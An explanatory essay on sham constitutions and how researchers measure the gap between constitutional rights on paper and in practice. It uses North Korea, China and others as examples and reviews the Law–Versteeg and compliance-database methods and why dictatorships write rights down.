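# Sham constitutions and the gap between written and enforced rights

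## What is a sham constitution?

A sham constitution is one that lists many rights in a country whose government respects few of them. The term comes from comparative constitutional law, the study of how constitutions differ between countries and how they work in practice. Governments commonly fail to respect rights they have written down, and a sham constitution is the extreme case.

The standard example is North Korea's constitution. Article 66 reads, in the English translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026* (2026), "Citizens have freedom of speech, publication, assembly, demonstration, and association." The same article commits the state to securing conditions for democratic parties and social organizations to act freely. Article 67 covers freedom of religion, and Article 74 covers freedom of residence and travel. North Koreans do not have these freedoms in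 practice. The government allows no independent press, no opposition and no public criticism of its leader, Kim Jong Un, and people who attempt any of these risk being sent to a prison camp.

The freedoms in Article 66 survived a heavy revision of the North Korean constitution. The Supreme People's Assembly, the country's legislature, last amended it on March 23, 2026. South Korea's unification ministry obtained the new text and published it in May, and in November the North Korean government posted a nearly identical version on its propaganda site Naenara, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026). The reported changes were a new article on territory, the removal of all references to unification with the South, and wider powers for Kim, including command of the nuclear forces. Neither that article nor Korea JoongAng Daily's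 *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* (2026) mentions a change to the rights clause. *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?*, an older essay which ConstitutionNet reposted, already listed free speech, assembly and association among the North Korean guarantees, so the promise predates the revision, although its exact wording may have changed.

Even finding out what the text says takes some work. Naenara took the constitution offline in March 2024 and didn't restore it for more than two and a half years. The May release was the first public version since September 2023 and included three further rounds of amendment, according to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026). The copy in Constitute's *Korea (Democratic People's Republic of)*, part of a widely used online library of constitutions, lacks every amendment since April 2019. The Korea Times reports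 that the November posting added a passage about cabinet meetings, while Korea JoongAng Daily reports that one was missing.

Kim had ordered phrases such as "peaceful unification" removed from the constitution because they clashed with his new policy toward the South. The speech clause clashes with his policy at least as badly, but it stayed, presumably because nobody inside the country can hold him to it.

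### Rights on paper and rights in practice

*Constitutions Rights and Courts* (Centre for Policy Alternatives, 2024) defines a constitution as the rules for how a country creates, interprets, administers and alters its laws. Most constitutions also contain a list of rights. Constitutionalism is a political community's commitment to stay within those rules, which can be strong in one decade and weak in the next. Ratnapala's *Australian Constitutional Law* (2012) similarly distinguishes a constitution in the descriptive sense, which any organized state has, from a constitution in the philosophical sense, which only a state with limited government has. It adds that no state fully reaches the ideal, though some come much closer than others. North Korea has a constitution only in the descriptive sense.

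A de jure right is a right as written in the constitution, and a de facto right is that same right as the government respects it in practice. The de jure-de facto gap is the shortfall between the two. Constitutional compliance is the degree to which a government keeps its constitution's promises. The Soviet constitution, for example, guaranteed freedom of speech, but the government punished people for what they said.

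The gap between written and enforced rights varies in size, and within one country it can differ from right to right. It also exists outside dictatorships like North Korea. Mila Versteeg, a University of Virginia law professor who has done much of the statistical work on the subject, told the university's news site, UVA Today, that only 12.3 percent of countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban.

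### Four kinds of constitution

Versteeg and the legal scholar David Law sorted constitutions by how much the text promises and how much the government delivers. Law described the approach in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), a post on I-CONnect, a blog about comparative constitutional law. They looked at three groups of rights: personal integrity rights (such as freedom from torture), civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. These two measures give four combinations.

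- A sham constitution contains many rights that the government ignores. Sudan was the worst case in Law and Versteeg's 2012 ranking, with Zimbabwe close behind.
- A weak constitution contains few rights, and the government respects few. Saudi Arabia fits: its Basic Law of 1992 has no right to free speech, assembly or association, and the monarchy allows none of them.
- A strong constitution contains many rights, and the government largely respects them. Germany fits, with a Basic Law that opens with a catalogue of fundamental rights and a constitutional court that strikes down laws in breach of it.
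- The remaining combination is a modest text with a good record, a government that respects more than its constitution obliges it to. Australia is the clearest case.

The Australian constitution has no bill of rights. It contains a few guarantees, on religion and jury trial for example, but no explicit guarantee of free speech. Yet Ratnapala judges that Australia has strong constitutional government compared with other countries, and he credits its institutions and political culture as well as its constitutional documents. Some of the protection is still legal. The High Court has read a freedom of political communication into the constitution's provisions on elected government, and ordinary statutes and judge-made law provide much of the rest. Australia shows that a government can respect a right its constitution doesn't name, so a written list cannot be the only thing that protects rights.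 Britain, which has never had a single written constitution, is another example.

The sham label measures a government against its own promises, so countries that promise little "don't do too badly, regardless of how they actually behave," as Law put it. If North Korea removed Article 66 from its constitution, it would move some way from sham toward weak, but its people would be no freer. A ranking of shams is therefore a poor guide to where repression is worst. The Ugandan law lecturer Busingye Kabumba had called his country's 1995 constitution an "illusory law" and a farce that the president used to extend his hold on power. Law agreed that Uganda's record was bad, particularly on personal integrity rights, but the country did not make the list of the 25 worst shams.

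Some dictatorships leave rights out of their constitutions. Law and Versteeg, in *Constitutional Variation Among Strains of Authoritarianism*, found that monarchies and military regimes are more likely to do this than civilian dictatorships. Such omissions have probably become less common overall, because constitutions now list more rights. The average number in a national constitution rose from 20 in 1946 to 42 in 2016, according to *three trends in constitutional rights protection*, a post on the law blog Summary, Judgment.

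### Parchment barriers and façade constitutions

People worried about unenforced constitutional limits long before anyone measured them. James Madison, one of the main drafters of the United States Constitution, argued in *Federalist* No. 48 (1788) that marking the boundaries between the branches of government on paper was not enough to restrain ambitious politicians. He had watched state legislatures overrun such "parchment barriers." Later that year he used the phrase again in a letter to Thomas Jefferson, writing that popular majorities had violated bills of rights in every state. The people who wrote those state constitutions mostly meant what they wrote, but the barriers failed when a majority wanted something badly enough.

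In 1962, the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori distinguished façade constitutions from nominal ones. A nominal constitution openly describes a system of unlimited power and does not restrain it. A façade constitution looks like a real one, but the rulers disregard the guarantees it contains. *The Constitutional Theory of the Working Constitution* (Graber, 2023) still applies the term in this sense to China and the former Soviet Union.

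Sartori's nominal constitution is close to what Law and Versteeg call weak, and his façade constitution is close to their sham. A single constitution can be both nominal and a façade. Under the preamble to North Korea's constitution, the state runs all its affairs in accordance with the ideas and intentions of the Leader, and Article 9 puts all the country's activities under the leadership of the Workers' Party. These passages accurately describe who rules the country, and only the chapter on citizens' rights is misleading.

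Some scholars dislike the word "sham". Frankenberg (2018) argues in *Authoritarian Constitutionalism* that authoritarian constitutions should not be dismissed as sham or window-dressing, because they are written for a purpose and for audiences at home and abroad. One typical feature he names is "participation as complicity", the practice of drawing citizens into the regime's projects. Article 11 of the North Korean constitution, on mass movements and patriotic campaigns, can be read as an example. The care with which Kim's government edits the constitution supports his argument, since a regime that thought the document worthless would not bother. But his objection is to the claim that such constitutions do nothing. Here, "sham" means only that a constitution's rights are not enforced, which can be true even when the constitution is useful to the ruler.

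A false promise in a constitution can still have an effect. Madison came to accept that a bill of rights would at least give people something to appeal to when a government acted against them. Chinese reformers have made this kind of appeal, lobbying their government to honor commitments already in the constitution, as the law professor Richard Albert described in a post under I-CONnect's *Sham Constitution* tag.

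### Unwilling or unable

Niger's constitution guarantees every citizen health care and education. When the ConstitutionNet essay appeared, Niger ranked last of 182 countries on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, schooling and life expectancy, and fewer than 30 percent of its adults could read. Niger and North Korea both have constitutions that grant rights their citizens lack in practice, but for very different reasons. A government with almost no tax revenue cannot staff a clinic in every district even if it wants to, whereas North Korea's government could stop jailing critics at no cost to its budget.

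The essay treats both countries' constitutions as shams. It seems better to distinguish them and reserve "deliberate sham" for cases where a government could keep its promises but chooses not to. Law and Versteeg's scores include socioeconomic rights, so a poor state with an ambitious constitution may score badly even if its government acts in good faith.

Rights do not divide neatly along this line, however. Protecting freedoms also takes money, and a weak state may be unable to stop its police from beating suspects because it cannot pay, train or supervise them. An oil-rich government that leaves its schools without roofs is unwilling, whatever it says about resources. Motive is hard to observe from outside, but three kinds of evidence help: whether equally poor countries do better, whether the government's record improves when its revenue rises, and whether it punishes people for claiming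 the right. The third is the strongest, because poverty may explain a missing clinic but not the arrest of someone who complained about it.

Constitutional promises can also be insincere outside dictatorships. Hamoudi (2020) borrows the term "promissory fraud" from contract disputes, where it refers to a promise that one party never intended to keep. He applies it to the making of the constitutions of Iraq and India, particularly the debates over personal law, the religious rules on matters such as marriage and inheritance. Drafters who cannot settle a dispute may promise something to one side simply to get the document adopted. India is a democracy with active courts, so an insincere clause can appear in a constitution that is not a sham as a whole.

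### The missing enforcer

When a tenant breaks a lease, the landlord can sue, and if the tenant ignores the judgment, the court sends officers to enforce it. This works because the state is stronger than both of them. It fails for a constitution, which is meant to bind the state itself, because the officers who would have to enforce a judgment work for the party that lost. In a federation, the national government can enforce rulings against a member state, as President Eisenhower did in 1957 when he sent troops to Arkansas to enforce a school desegregation ruling against the governor. But someone still has to restrain the president. Foreign governments and international courts can condemn and sanction, but they have no police force inside the country.

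North Korea's 2026 constitutional revision abolished the legislature's power to recall the president of the State Affairs Commission, the office Kim Jong Un holds, according to Anadolu Agency's *North Korea removes all references to Korean reunification from Constitution* (2026). Both on paper and in practice, the country now comes close to what the Centre for Policy Alternatives calls an absolutist constitution, one whose working rule is that the ruler is above the law.

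In most countries, a ruler's orders take effect only if soldiers, officials, judges and taxpayers go along with them, and by refusing, these people can sometimes deter the ruler from breaking the constitution. If their ability to refuse is part of what has made written limits hold, a government or company with AI that could do most of the work it now needs people for might be free to ignore those limits. This is an inference from the history of states that did need people's cooperation.

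## How is the gap between written and practiced rights measured, and how wide is it?

To measure the gap, researchers compare what a constitution promises with what the government does about the same right in the same year. Anyone can read the text to see whether it bans torture, but governments torture people in secret, so information about practice has to come from human rights reports, official statistics or people who know the country well. Researchers must then decide how much abuse amounts to a broken promise.

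Three measures cover most of the world. Law and Versteeg built the earliest for their 2013 article *Sham Constitutions*. Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt (2023) introduced a larger one in *The comparative constitutional compliance database*, covering 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, bases its indicator on asking experts whether a country's executive respects the constitution.

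### The share of promises kept

Law and Versteeg looked for 15 rights in 729 constitutions that 188 countries adopted between 1946 and 2010. Five protect people who are detained or prosecuted: bans on arbitrary arrest, torture and the death penalty, the right to a fair trial, and habeas corpus, which lets prisoners ask a judge to review their detention. Another five are the right to vote and the freedoms of movement, religion, assembly or association, and press or expression. The rest cover health, education, minority rights, and equality between men and women in marriage and at work.

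Law and Versteeg give a country one point for each of these rights that its constitution contains, and up to one more for how well the government respects that right in practice. They divide the points for practice by the points for promises, so scores range from 0, when the government keeps none of its promises, to 1, when it keeps them all. For example, if a constitution contains 12 of the 15 rights, and the government fully respects four, half respects four and ignores four, the country earns 6 of a possible 12 points for practice and scores 0.5. The score excludes rights that the constitution omits. Law and Versteeg track respect for those separately as "overperformance", which is where Australia's good record would show up.

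Law and Versteeg took most of their information about practice from the CIRI dataset, in which the political scientists David Cingranelli and David Richards graded governments' conduct from 1981 to 2010. They filled the gaps from four other sources, including Amnesty International and the World Bank. For health and education they used life expectancy and literacy, and they had to decide for themselves what figures a country at a given level of development should reach.

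The share of promises kept is not enough to identify a sham constitution. A state that promises two rights and violates both scores 0, as does a state that promises all 15 and violates every one. Law and Versteeg's ranking does not class countries that promise little as shams, so it must also take the number of promises into account.

### The compliance database

Gutmann and colleagues check 14 constitutional rules, which they sort into four groups:

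- Property rights and the rule of law: private property, judicial independence, equality before the law, and the rule of law.
- Political rights: freedom of association, freedom of assembly, and the right to form parties.
- Civil rights: free media, free speech, free movement, and religious freedom.
- Basic human rights: the right to life, freedom from slavery, and protection from torture.

The list leaves out health, schooling and other public services, so a government like Niger's does not lose points for clinics it cannot afford.

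The database takes its information on constitutional texts from the Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic project that codes English translations of national constitutions going back to 1789. Two people code each constitution independently, and a third settles their disagreements. A constitution counts as promising a right if it contains at least one relevant clause. For example, it promises free media if it either guarantees them or prohibits censorship.

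The database measures practice using V-Dem, which drew on the judgments of more than 3,500 country experts for the edition that Gutmann and colleagues used. V-Dem typically offers its experts five answers to a question, ranging from the worst conduct to the best. Gutmann and colleagues count the top two answers as a kept promise and the lower three as a broken one. A government that generally allows peaceful assemblies but in rare cases arbitrarily refuses one therefore still counts as keeping a promise of freedom of assembly. Where several V-Dem questions bear on one rule, the government has to receive one of the top two answers on all of them.

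Each rule then scores 1 if the constitution promises it and the government keeps the promise, 0 if the government breaks the promise, and 0.5 if the constitution does not contain the rule, whatever the government does. Gutmann and colleagues reason that every country starts at 0.5 and can move up or down only by making a promise. North Korea's speech clause therefore scores 0. Saudi Arabia, whose constitution does not promise free speech, scores 0.5, although Saudis cannot criticize their rulers either. Law and Versteeg cite the Saudi text as an example of candor because it requires the media to "employ courteous language" and follow state regulation.

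Gutmann and colleagues then combine the 14 values into one score. They first reduce each group to a single number by factor analysis, a statistical technique that gives more weight to the rules that best represent their group. They then average the four numbers and rescale the result so that country-years (one country in one year) since 1900 have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores run from −1.86 to 1.97, and higher scores are better.

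### V-Dem's expert rating

For V-Dem's own indicator, experts rate the executive on a five-point scale, without using a list of rules. The scale runs from violating the constitution "whenever they want to, without legal consequences" to never violating it. A statistical model then combines several experts' ratings for each country.

Experts answering this question can consider any part of the constitution, including term limits and emergency powers, which the other two measures leave out. But nobody knows which parts the experts have in mind, or whether a specialist on Iran and a specialist on France mean the same thing by respect. Experts may rely on their own reading of the text or wait for a national court to find a violation. Gutmann and colleagues also found ratings for years in which a country was not independent and had no national constitution to respect: Afghanistan before 1919,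 Algeria before 1962, and Angola before 1975.

### A worked example

The effect of the 0.5 is easiest to see with plain averages instead of factor analysis. A state that promises 2 of the 14 rules and keeps neither scores 0 under Law and Versteeg's rule, because it keeps none of its promises. Under the database's coding, it gets nothing for the two broken promises and half a point for each of the 12 rules its constitution omits, so it scores 6 out of 14, or 0.43. A state that promises all 14 rules and keeps 7 scores 0.5 under either rule.

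| Rules promised | Rules kept | Share of promises kept | Database coding, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 14 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 14 | 1 | 1 |

A short formula connects the two scores. If a constitution promises P of the 14 rules and the government keeps K of them, the plain average under the database's coding is

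0.5 + (P/14) × (K/P − 0.5)

Here K/P is Law and Versteeg's share. The database's coding shrinks the distance between that share and one half in proportion to how few rules the constitution promises. A government that keeps more than half of its promises scores above 0.5 under both measures, however short its constitution is. But under the database's coding, a country with a short constitution always scores near 0.5, so Australia cannot come close to the top however well its government behaves.

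The database's coding separates a sham constitution from a weak one, which the bare share cannot do. A state that promises all 14 rules and keeps none scores 0, while one that promises two and keeps neither scores 0.43. The drawback is that a state promising all 14 and keeping six also scores 0.43 (fourth row of the table), although its people have six protected rights and people under the two-promise constitution may have none. Giving half a point for each omitted rule is a judgment, and a different value would rank countries differently.

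### How far the measures agree

Gutmann and colleagues applied Law and Versteeg's formula to their own data and compared the results with their preferred scores. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 would mean the two sets lined up perfectly. The average constitution in the data contains about nine of the 14 rules, so the half points seldom matter much. Both sets of scores use the same texts and ratings, so the correlation shows only that the choice of formula makes little difference. If V-Dem's experts were wrong about a country, both of its scores would be wrong.

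Law and Versteeg's original scores make a better check because they rest mostly on CIRI's information about practice. In Gutmann and colleagues' comparison for 2010, they correlate at 0.71 with the database's main score and at 0.77 with the version that uses Law and Versteeg's formula. V-Dem's expert rating correlates at 0.67 with the main score and at 0.73 with the version that uses the share of promises kept. A correlation of 0.7 means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. That is enough to distinguish Sudan from Portugal and to compare large groups of countries, but two similar countries could easily switch places in the ranking under a different measure.

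The measures differ most for dictatorships. V-Dem's experts rated China above the United States on respect for the constitution in the most recent years of the data, which end in 2020. Their rating of China has improved dramatically over the past century, while its compliance score in the database has declined. They also rated communist Hungary well above its database score, and they put the Middle East only slightly below the world average, whereas the database puts it among the worst regions. Gutmann and colleagues find the rating of China hard to justify and suggest that the experts may think of different rules or hold such countries to a different standard.

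The text of China's constitution may explain part of it. Since 2018, Article 1 has named the leadership of the Communist Party as the defining feature of the country's socialism. An expert who thinks mainly of how the constitution distributes power could fairly conclude that China's leaders act as it prescribes, but one who thinks of Article 35, which grants freedom of speech and of the press, could not. The database's coding depends entirely on rights clauses like Article 35, which are the ones that matter for the gap between written and enforced rights.

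### How wide the gap is

Standardized scores show how countries compare, but not how many promises a typical government keeps. That can be roughly estimated from the published range of scores, which under Law and Versteeg's formula runs from −1.27 to 1.41, with an average of 0. Among more than 10,000 country-years, it is likely that at least one government kept none of its promises and at least one kept them all. If so, the average lies 47 percent of the way from the bottom to the top. The average government since 1900 has then kept a little under half of whichever of the 14 rules its constitution contained, with the four groups counting equally. Compliance rose late in the period, so today's figure is probably higher.

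The rise came mostly around 1990, at the end of the Cold War. It was steepest in the Americas, and Africa and Europe also improved sharply. Constitutions were growing longer over the same decades, which might have inflated the scores, since a government can earn more than 0.5 for a rule only after promising it. But the share of promises kept, which doesn't depend on how many were made, followed almost the same path. A bigger complication is that the set of countries changed. The Czech Republic, Estonia and Lithuania appeared or reappeared as independent states in the early 1990s and scored very well, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan also became independent and scored very badly. Part of the change in the world average therefore comes from new countries rather than from improvement by existing governments. V-Dem's expert rating has similar short-term ups and downs but no comparable long-term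 rise.

Most countries had low scores in the 1950s and the 1970s. Today they form two clusters, one high and one low, so relatively few governments score near the world average. Compliance with each of the four groups of rules follows a similar path over time.

The table gives the countries with the best and worst average scores in four decades.

| Decade | Highest scores | Lowest scores, worst first |
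|---|---|---|
| 1950–59 | Costa Rica, Germany, Iceland, Luxembourg, Denmark and Ireland (tied) | Hungary, El Salvador, Nicaragua, Libya, Syria |
| 1970–79 | Costa Rica, Germany, Sweden, Barbados, Spain | Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Haiti, Angola |
| 1990–99 | Czech Republic and Lithuania (tied), Portugal and Spain (tied), Costa Rica | Eritrea, Sudan, Turkmenistan, Afghanistan, Tajikistan |
| 2010–19 | Czech Republic and Lithuania (tied), Barbados, Estonia, Portugal and Spain (tied) | Eritrea, Uzbekistan, Sudan, Burundi, Rwanda |

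Every country in the middle column was a democracy under the classification Gutmann and colleagues use. Among the worst performers, only Guatemala in the 1970s, when army officers held the presidency, and Burundi in the 2010s count as democracies. Sudan, which led Law and Versteeg's list of shams, is also near the bottom here. This agreement is meaningful because the two teams used different information about practice.

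Some of the rankings need explanation. Spain ranks fifth in the 1970s, although Francisco Franco ruled it until late 1975. Its average probably covers only the last years of the decade, after Spain adopted its democratic constitution in 1978. Eritrea ranks last in two decades, but its government never put its 1997 constitution into effect, and it is debatable whether a government can break a constitution it never allowed to operate. North Korea is missing from the bottom five, perhaps because its constitution omits some of the 14 rules and so receives half points for them.

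### What goes with compliance

Compliance has a correlation of 0.72 with democracy and 0.26 with income per person, so democracy accounts for about half of the variation in compliance and income for about 7 percent. Compliance is highest in democracies with parliamentary or mixed systems and lowest in military dictatorships. Law and Versteeg had also considered wealth, region and the strength of democracy as influences on whether governments honor their constitutions.

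Both correlations partly reflect which rules the database covers. Freedom of association, freedom of assembly and the right to form parties are part of what makes a country democratic, so some overlap with democracy is built in. The weak correlation with income would probably be stronger if the database included the rights to health and education, as Law and Versteeg's list does. A poor government can still respect press freedom, and the weak correlation suggests that many do.

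Compliance also varies with legal tradition and colonial history. Since 1990, it has been highest in countries with German or Scandinavian legal traditions, well ahead of common law countries such as Britain's former colonies, and lowest in countries with French-style civil law. Countries that were never colonized do better than former colonies, although Spain's former colonies improved a great deal between 1950 and 2000. These comparisons of group averages don't show whether the legal tradition or something that came with it makes the difference.

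The number of promises in a constitution has little to do with how well the government keeps them. Its correlation with the database's main score is 0.15. Other evidence points to a cost of long lists. Chilton and Versteeg (2025), in *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, argue that extra rights can give a government excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes. They support this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, with data on many countries from 1946 to 2018, and with a case study. The two findings can both be true, because a comparison between countries with long and short constitutions cannot show what happens when one country lengthens its list. Young states tend to have long lists and poor records for reasons that predate their constitutions, as the authors of the Summary, Judgment post point out. Compliance does tend to be higher where the constitution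 allows the dismissal of a leader who violates it, and it improves after a country adopts a new constitution but not after amendments, according to Metelska-Szaniawska, Gutmann and Voigt, in *Can new constitutions tighten the reins?*

### Recent falls

Compliance fell significantly in Poland and Hungary in the decade before 2020 by every measure that Gutmann and colleagues compared. In India, the database shows a dramatic fall over the same decade, but V-Dem's expert rating does not. In the United States, compliance fell by every measure, though the database's main score fell less than the others. Americans have not amended their constitution since 1992, so the whole decline there comes from changes in what the government does.

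These figures stop at 2020, so they miss Poland's change of government in 2023. The team has committed to at least one update a year on its home page, *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database*, but the 2023 article, which describes version 2.0, remains the published account of the scores. The Comparative Constitutions Project has also released version 5.0 of its data on constitutional texts, according to its *CCP Releases New Global Constitutional Data and Chronology on New Website*.

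For later years, the best evidence about practice comes from V-Dem. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other experts and covers the period to the end of 2025. According to its executive summary, the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, and 74 percent of the world's people live in autocracies. Democracy Without Borders notes that V-Dem counts India among those autocracies. Nearly a quarter of countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, and six of the ten countries where this decline was new were in Europe and North America, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline "unprecedented"*.

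These are measures of democracy, which can decline without any breach of a written rule. But the compliance database directly uses V-Dem's ratings of free media, courts and parties. Compliance has therefore probably continued to fall in the countries where those ratings got worse, unless their governments also deleted the corresponding promises.

### China's move from sham to weak

Law and Versteeg listed the 25 worst sham constitutions and the 25 weakest constitutions for different years. China was among the worst shams in 1986 (Albert 2013, *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*). By 2006 it had left that list and joined the 25 weakest.

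China made this move without reducing the rights it promised. It kept its 1982 constitution throughout, and in 2004 it added a sentence committing the state to respect human rights. The most likely explanation is that both lists rank countries against one another, and other countries added so many rights to their constitutions in those two decades that China's began to look short by comparison. China's constitution contained at least as many unkept promises in 2006 as it had 20 years earlier.

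The database's score for China moves the other way and fits the record better. It compares the government's conduct with 14 fixed rules, so longer constitutions elsewhere cannot change China's raw score. Over the past century Chinese governments have written more promises than they have kept, and the score has gone down.

### Where the numbers can go wrong

Legal scholars have had doubts about this kind of research for some time. *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law* (Petersen and Chatziathanasiou, 2021) reviews its methods. Most problems in measuring the gap come from the people who rate governments, the reports they rely on, the thresholds, and the meaning of the constitutional texts.

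Experts may let their general opinion of a government color their answers. Someone who dislikes a president may rate the courts, the press and the police all a little lower than a neutral observer would. Specific questions limit this problem, because an expert has less discretion in judging whether the state allows peaceful assemblies than in judging whether the executive respects the constitution. This is Gutmann and colleagues' main argument for their method over V-Dem's single question. Their scores still depend on V-Dem's experts, however, so if the specialists on a country share a bias, it will push both measures in the same direction, and the agreement between them will look like confirmation.

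CIRI's coders graded governments from published human rights reports, chiefly those of the US State Department and Amnesty International. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has argued that the monitors who write them look harder and judge more strictly than they used to, so the same conduct earns a worse grade in a later year. Gutmann and colleagues cite his 2019 article, *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, as a reason not to compare unadjusted CIRI data across years. If Fariss is right, Law and Versteeg's scores make the gap in 2010 look too wide compared with the gap in 1981. Comparisons between countries in a single year are much less affected. V-Dem's experts do not grade from a fixed set of reports, but their expectations may also have risen, which would hide some progress.

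The database's cut-off rule also hides some changes in government conduct. A government that slips from V-Dem's second-best answer to its third-best drops from 1 to 0, while one that slips from third-best to worst stays at 0. Costa Rica's score was 1.856 in the 1950s, the 1970s and the 1990s. Its government's conduct almost certainly changed over that time, but no change crossed a cut-off. The cut-offs may explain why the American decline looks smaller in the database's main score. The figure on torture bans that Versteeg gave UVA Today counts only countries that fully uphold them. A looser threshold like the database's would count more governments as compliant, even if police treated prisoners no differently.

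The database's rules for combining evidence also tend to widen the measured gap. Any one of several clauses is enough to establish a promise, but a government must pass on every relevant question about practice to keep it. Some rights therefore look worse protected than others partly because V-Dem has more questions about them. Researchers are still revising the tools. One of the database's three creators has since worked with two colleagues on further compliance indicators (Metelska-Szaniawska, Lewczuk and Mętrak 2025, *Economic consequences of respecting and violating constitutions revisited*).

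People disagree about what a constitution promises, which is the hardest problem in measuring the gap. A coder who finds no guarantee of free speech in Australia's constitution enters 0.5, but an Australian lawyer would enter 1, citing the High Court's rulings on political communication. Most constitutions also allow limits on rights. Germany's Basic Law guarantees free expression but lets general laws restrict it, and German courts have upheld the criminal ban on Holocaust denial. V-Dem's experts answer the same questions about every country, so they measure German practice against a common standard for free speech, which may be stricter or looser than the Basic Law's.

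Counting only the violations that a country's own courts have found would work tolerably in Germany. But where the government has filled the constitutional court with loyalists, the court would find few violations, and the government would look more compliant the more thoroughly it controlled the judges. This problem arose in Poland after 2015, when the government and its critics disagreed about which judges lawfully sat on the Constitutional Tribunal, the court with the final say on what the Polish constitution means.

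## Why do authoritarian governments write down rights they do not honor?

Writing a constitution takes work, even for a dictatorship. Myanmar's military government spent 17 years on the one it adopted in 2008, and Stalin personally helped draft the Soviet constitution of 1936. Ginsburg and Simpser (2013), in their *Introduction* to the essay collection *Constitutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, ask why rulers would bother if these documents were meaningless. They question the usual answer, that a constitution makes a government look legitimate, because it is unclear how an obvious sham could do that.

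Researchers have proposed five main explanations. A constitution may be a display for foreigners or citizens, a set of rules for dividing power within the ruling group, a statement of goals, a promise to investors or allies, or a text that drafters copied with little thought. But a ruler chooses both whether to have a constitution and whether to put rights in it, and an explanation of one choice may not explain the other. For example, generals can use a constitution to divide up the offices of state without including a right to free speech.

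### Display

Law and Versteeg compare some constitutions to the fake villages that, according to legend, Field Marshal Potemkin built along the Dnieper to impress the Russian empress. They argue that a government risks isolation abroad if it won't even profess support for human rights and democracy, while nobody at home or abroad can make it keep the promises it writes down. It therefore has little to lose by making false promises. Even an obvious sham could help a regime, because a friendly government that wants to keep sending aid may need only a document to point to, whether or not its officials believe it.

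Egypt's 2005 amendment fits this explanation. In response to American pressure to liberalize, President Hosni Mubarak rewrote the constitution's article on presidential elections. Only parties that had existed for five years and held five percent of the seats in each house of parliament could nominate a candidate, and only his own party qualified. Other legal parties could take part in the first election, but the Muslim Brotherhood was not a legal party. Mubarak could therefore follow the new rules and stay in power. In *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?*, a 2014 post on Cambridge University Press's blog, Tom Ginsburg judges that the change was just democratic enough to hold off further American pressure.

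Egyptians were an audience too. According to the legal scholar Kristen Stilt, earlier and later amendments helped present Mubarak and his predecessor, Anwar Sadat, as "just and pious" presidents who respected the law and private property, unlike Gamal Abdel Nasser before them. Massoud (2015) summarizes her reading in *Constitutions in Authoritarian Regimes*, his review of the collection.

North Korea's government kept the free speech clause in its constitution even while it kept the document offline, which is hard to explain if the clause was meant to impress foreigners. Other dictatorships openly limit rights in their constitutions. The first Soviet constitution, for example, allowed the state to take rights away from anyone who used them against the socialist revolution. Law and Versteeg suggest that empty promises can harm a regime and that an accurate constitution can be useful to it.

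They also found that monarchies and military regimes are more likely than civilian dictatorships to leave rights out. Display could explain this difference, since a king who claims his throne by descent or religion has less need to appear to rule by consent than a party leader who claims to speak for the people. But many of the ruling monarchies are in the Gulf, so region or religion might produce the same pattern.

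### Copied clauses

Autocracies include the right to form political parties in their constitutions almost as often as democracies do, at 41 and 43 percent, according to a 2014 working paper by Chilton and Versteeg. For the right to unionize or strike, the figures are 52 and 59 percent. If dictators chose each right for its effects, they would probably leave out the right to form parties, since parties help opponents organize. Elkins, Melton and Ginsburg note in *The Content of Authoritarian Constitutions* (2013) that about 90 percent of the constitutions in force in 2006 mentioned "democracy". According to Massoud, their statistical work suggests that the constitutions of dictatorships and democracies are becoming more alike, particularly in their provisions on rights and judicial independence.

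An obvious explanation is that drafters copy from other countries' constitutions and their own country's earlier ones, and a list of rights has become standard. A dictator who expects to ignore the list has little reason to edit it. Some of these rights would not constrain a dictator even if taken literally. Communist governments could promise workers the right to join a union because the party ran the only unions.

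However, the figures compare countries by their current form of government, not by who wrote the clauses, and governments often inherit their constitutions. Chile's generals ruled for seven years with parts of the democratic constitution of 1925 still in force, and the elected governments after them kept an amended version of the generals' own constitution. Albertus and Menaldo (2020), in *The Stickiness of 'Bad' Institutions*, write that most countries operate under constitutions of authoritarian origin, many of which long outlast the dictatorship. Some of the similarity must therefore come from democracies using dictators' texts and dictatorships using democratic ones. A better comparison would sort constitutions by who wrote them and use each text as it was adopted.

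### Goals and investors

Some constitutional promises that look empty at first are plans for later change. Mexico's 1917 constitution promised citizens land, education and labor rights. Ginsburg notes that an observer in 1930 might have called these promises a sham. Over the following decades they influenced land policy, and the government redistributed a large share of the country's farmland. In the collection, Gabriel Negretto's chapter on Latin American dictatorships from 1900 to 2008 also treats constitutions as important tools for military rulers who wanted to transform society.

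This explanation works best for promises that take money and time to keep, and badly for free speech and freedom from torture. A government that wanted its citizens to speak freely could immediately stop arresting them for what they say.

Investors are a narrower audience for a constitution than the general public, and they have more power to punish a broken promise because they can take their money elsewhere. *The Political Economy of Autocratic Constitutions* (Albertus and Menaldo 2013) argues that constitutions help dictators consolidate power, raise investment and speed up economic development while they and their associates continue to profit from office. It also argues that a constitution can do this without strengthening the dictator's challengers. If this is right, dictators should keep their promises about property and contracts more reliably than those about speech and assembly.

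Gutmann and colleagues' compliance database offers some evidence against this, since its scores for property rights and political rights have changed in similar ways over time. But those scores are world averages that include democracies, and a test would need data from dictatorships alone.

### Rules for the ruling group

Every dictator depends on officers, party officials or relatives, who want to know which powers are theirs and how to settle disputes. Ginsburg compares a constitution that sets out these rules to an operating manual.

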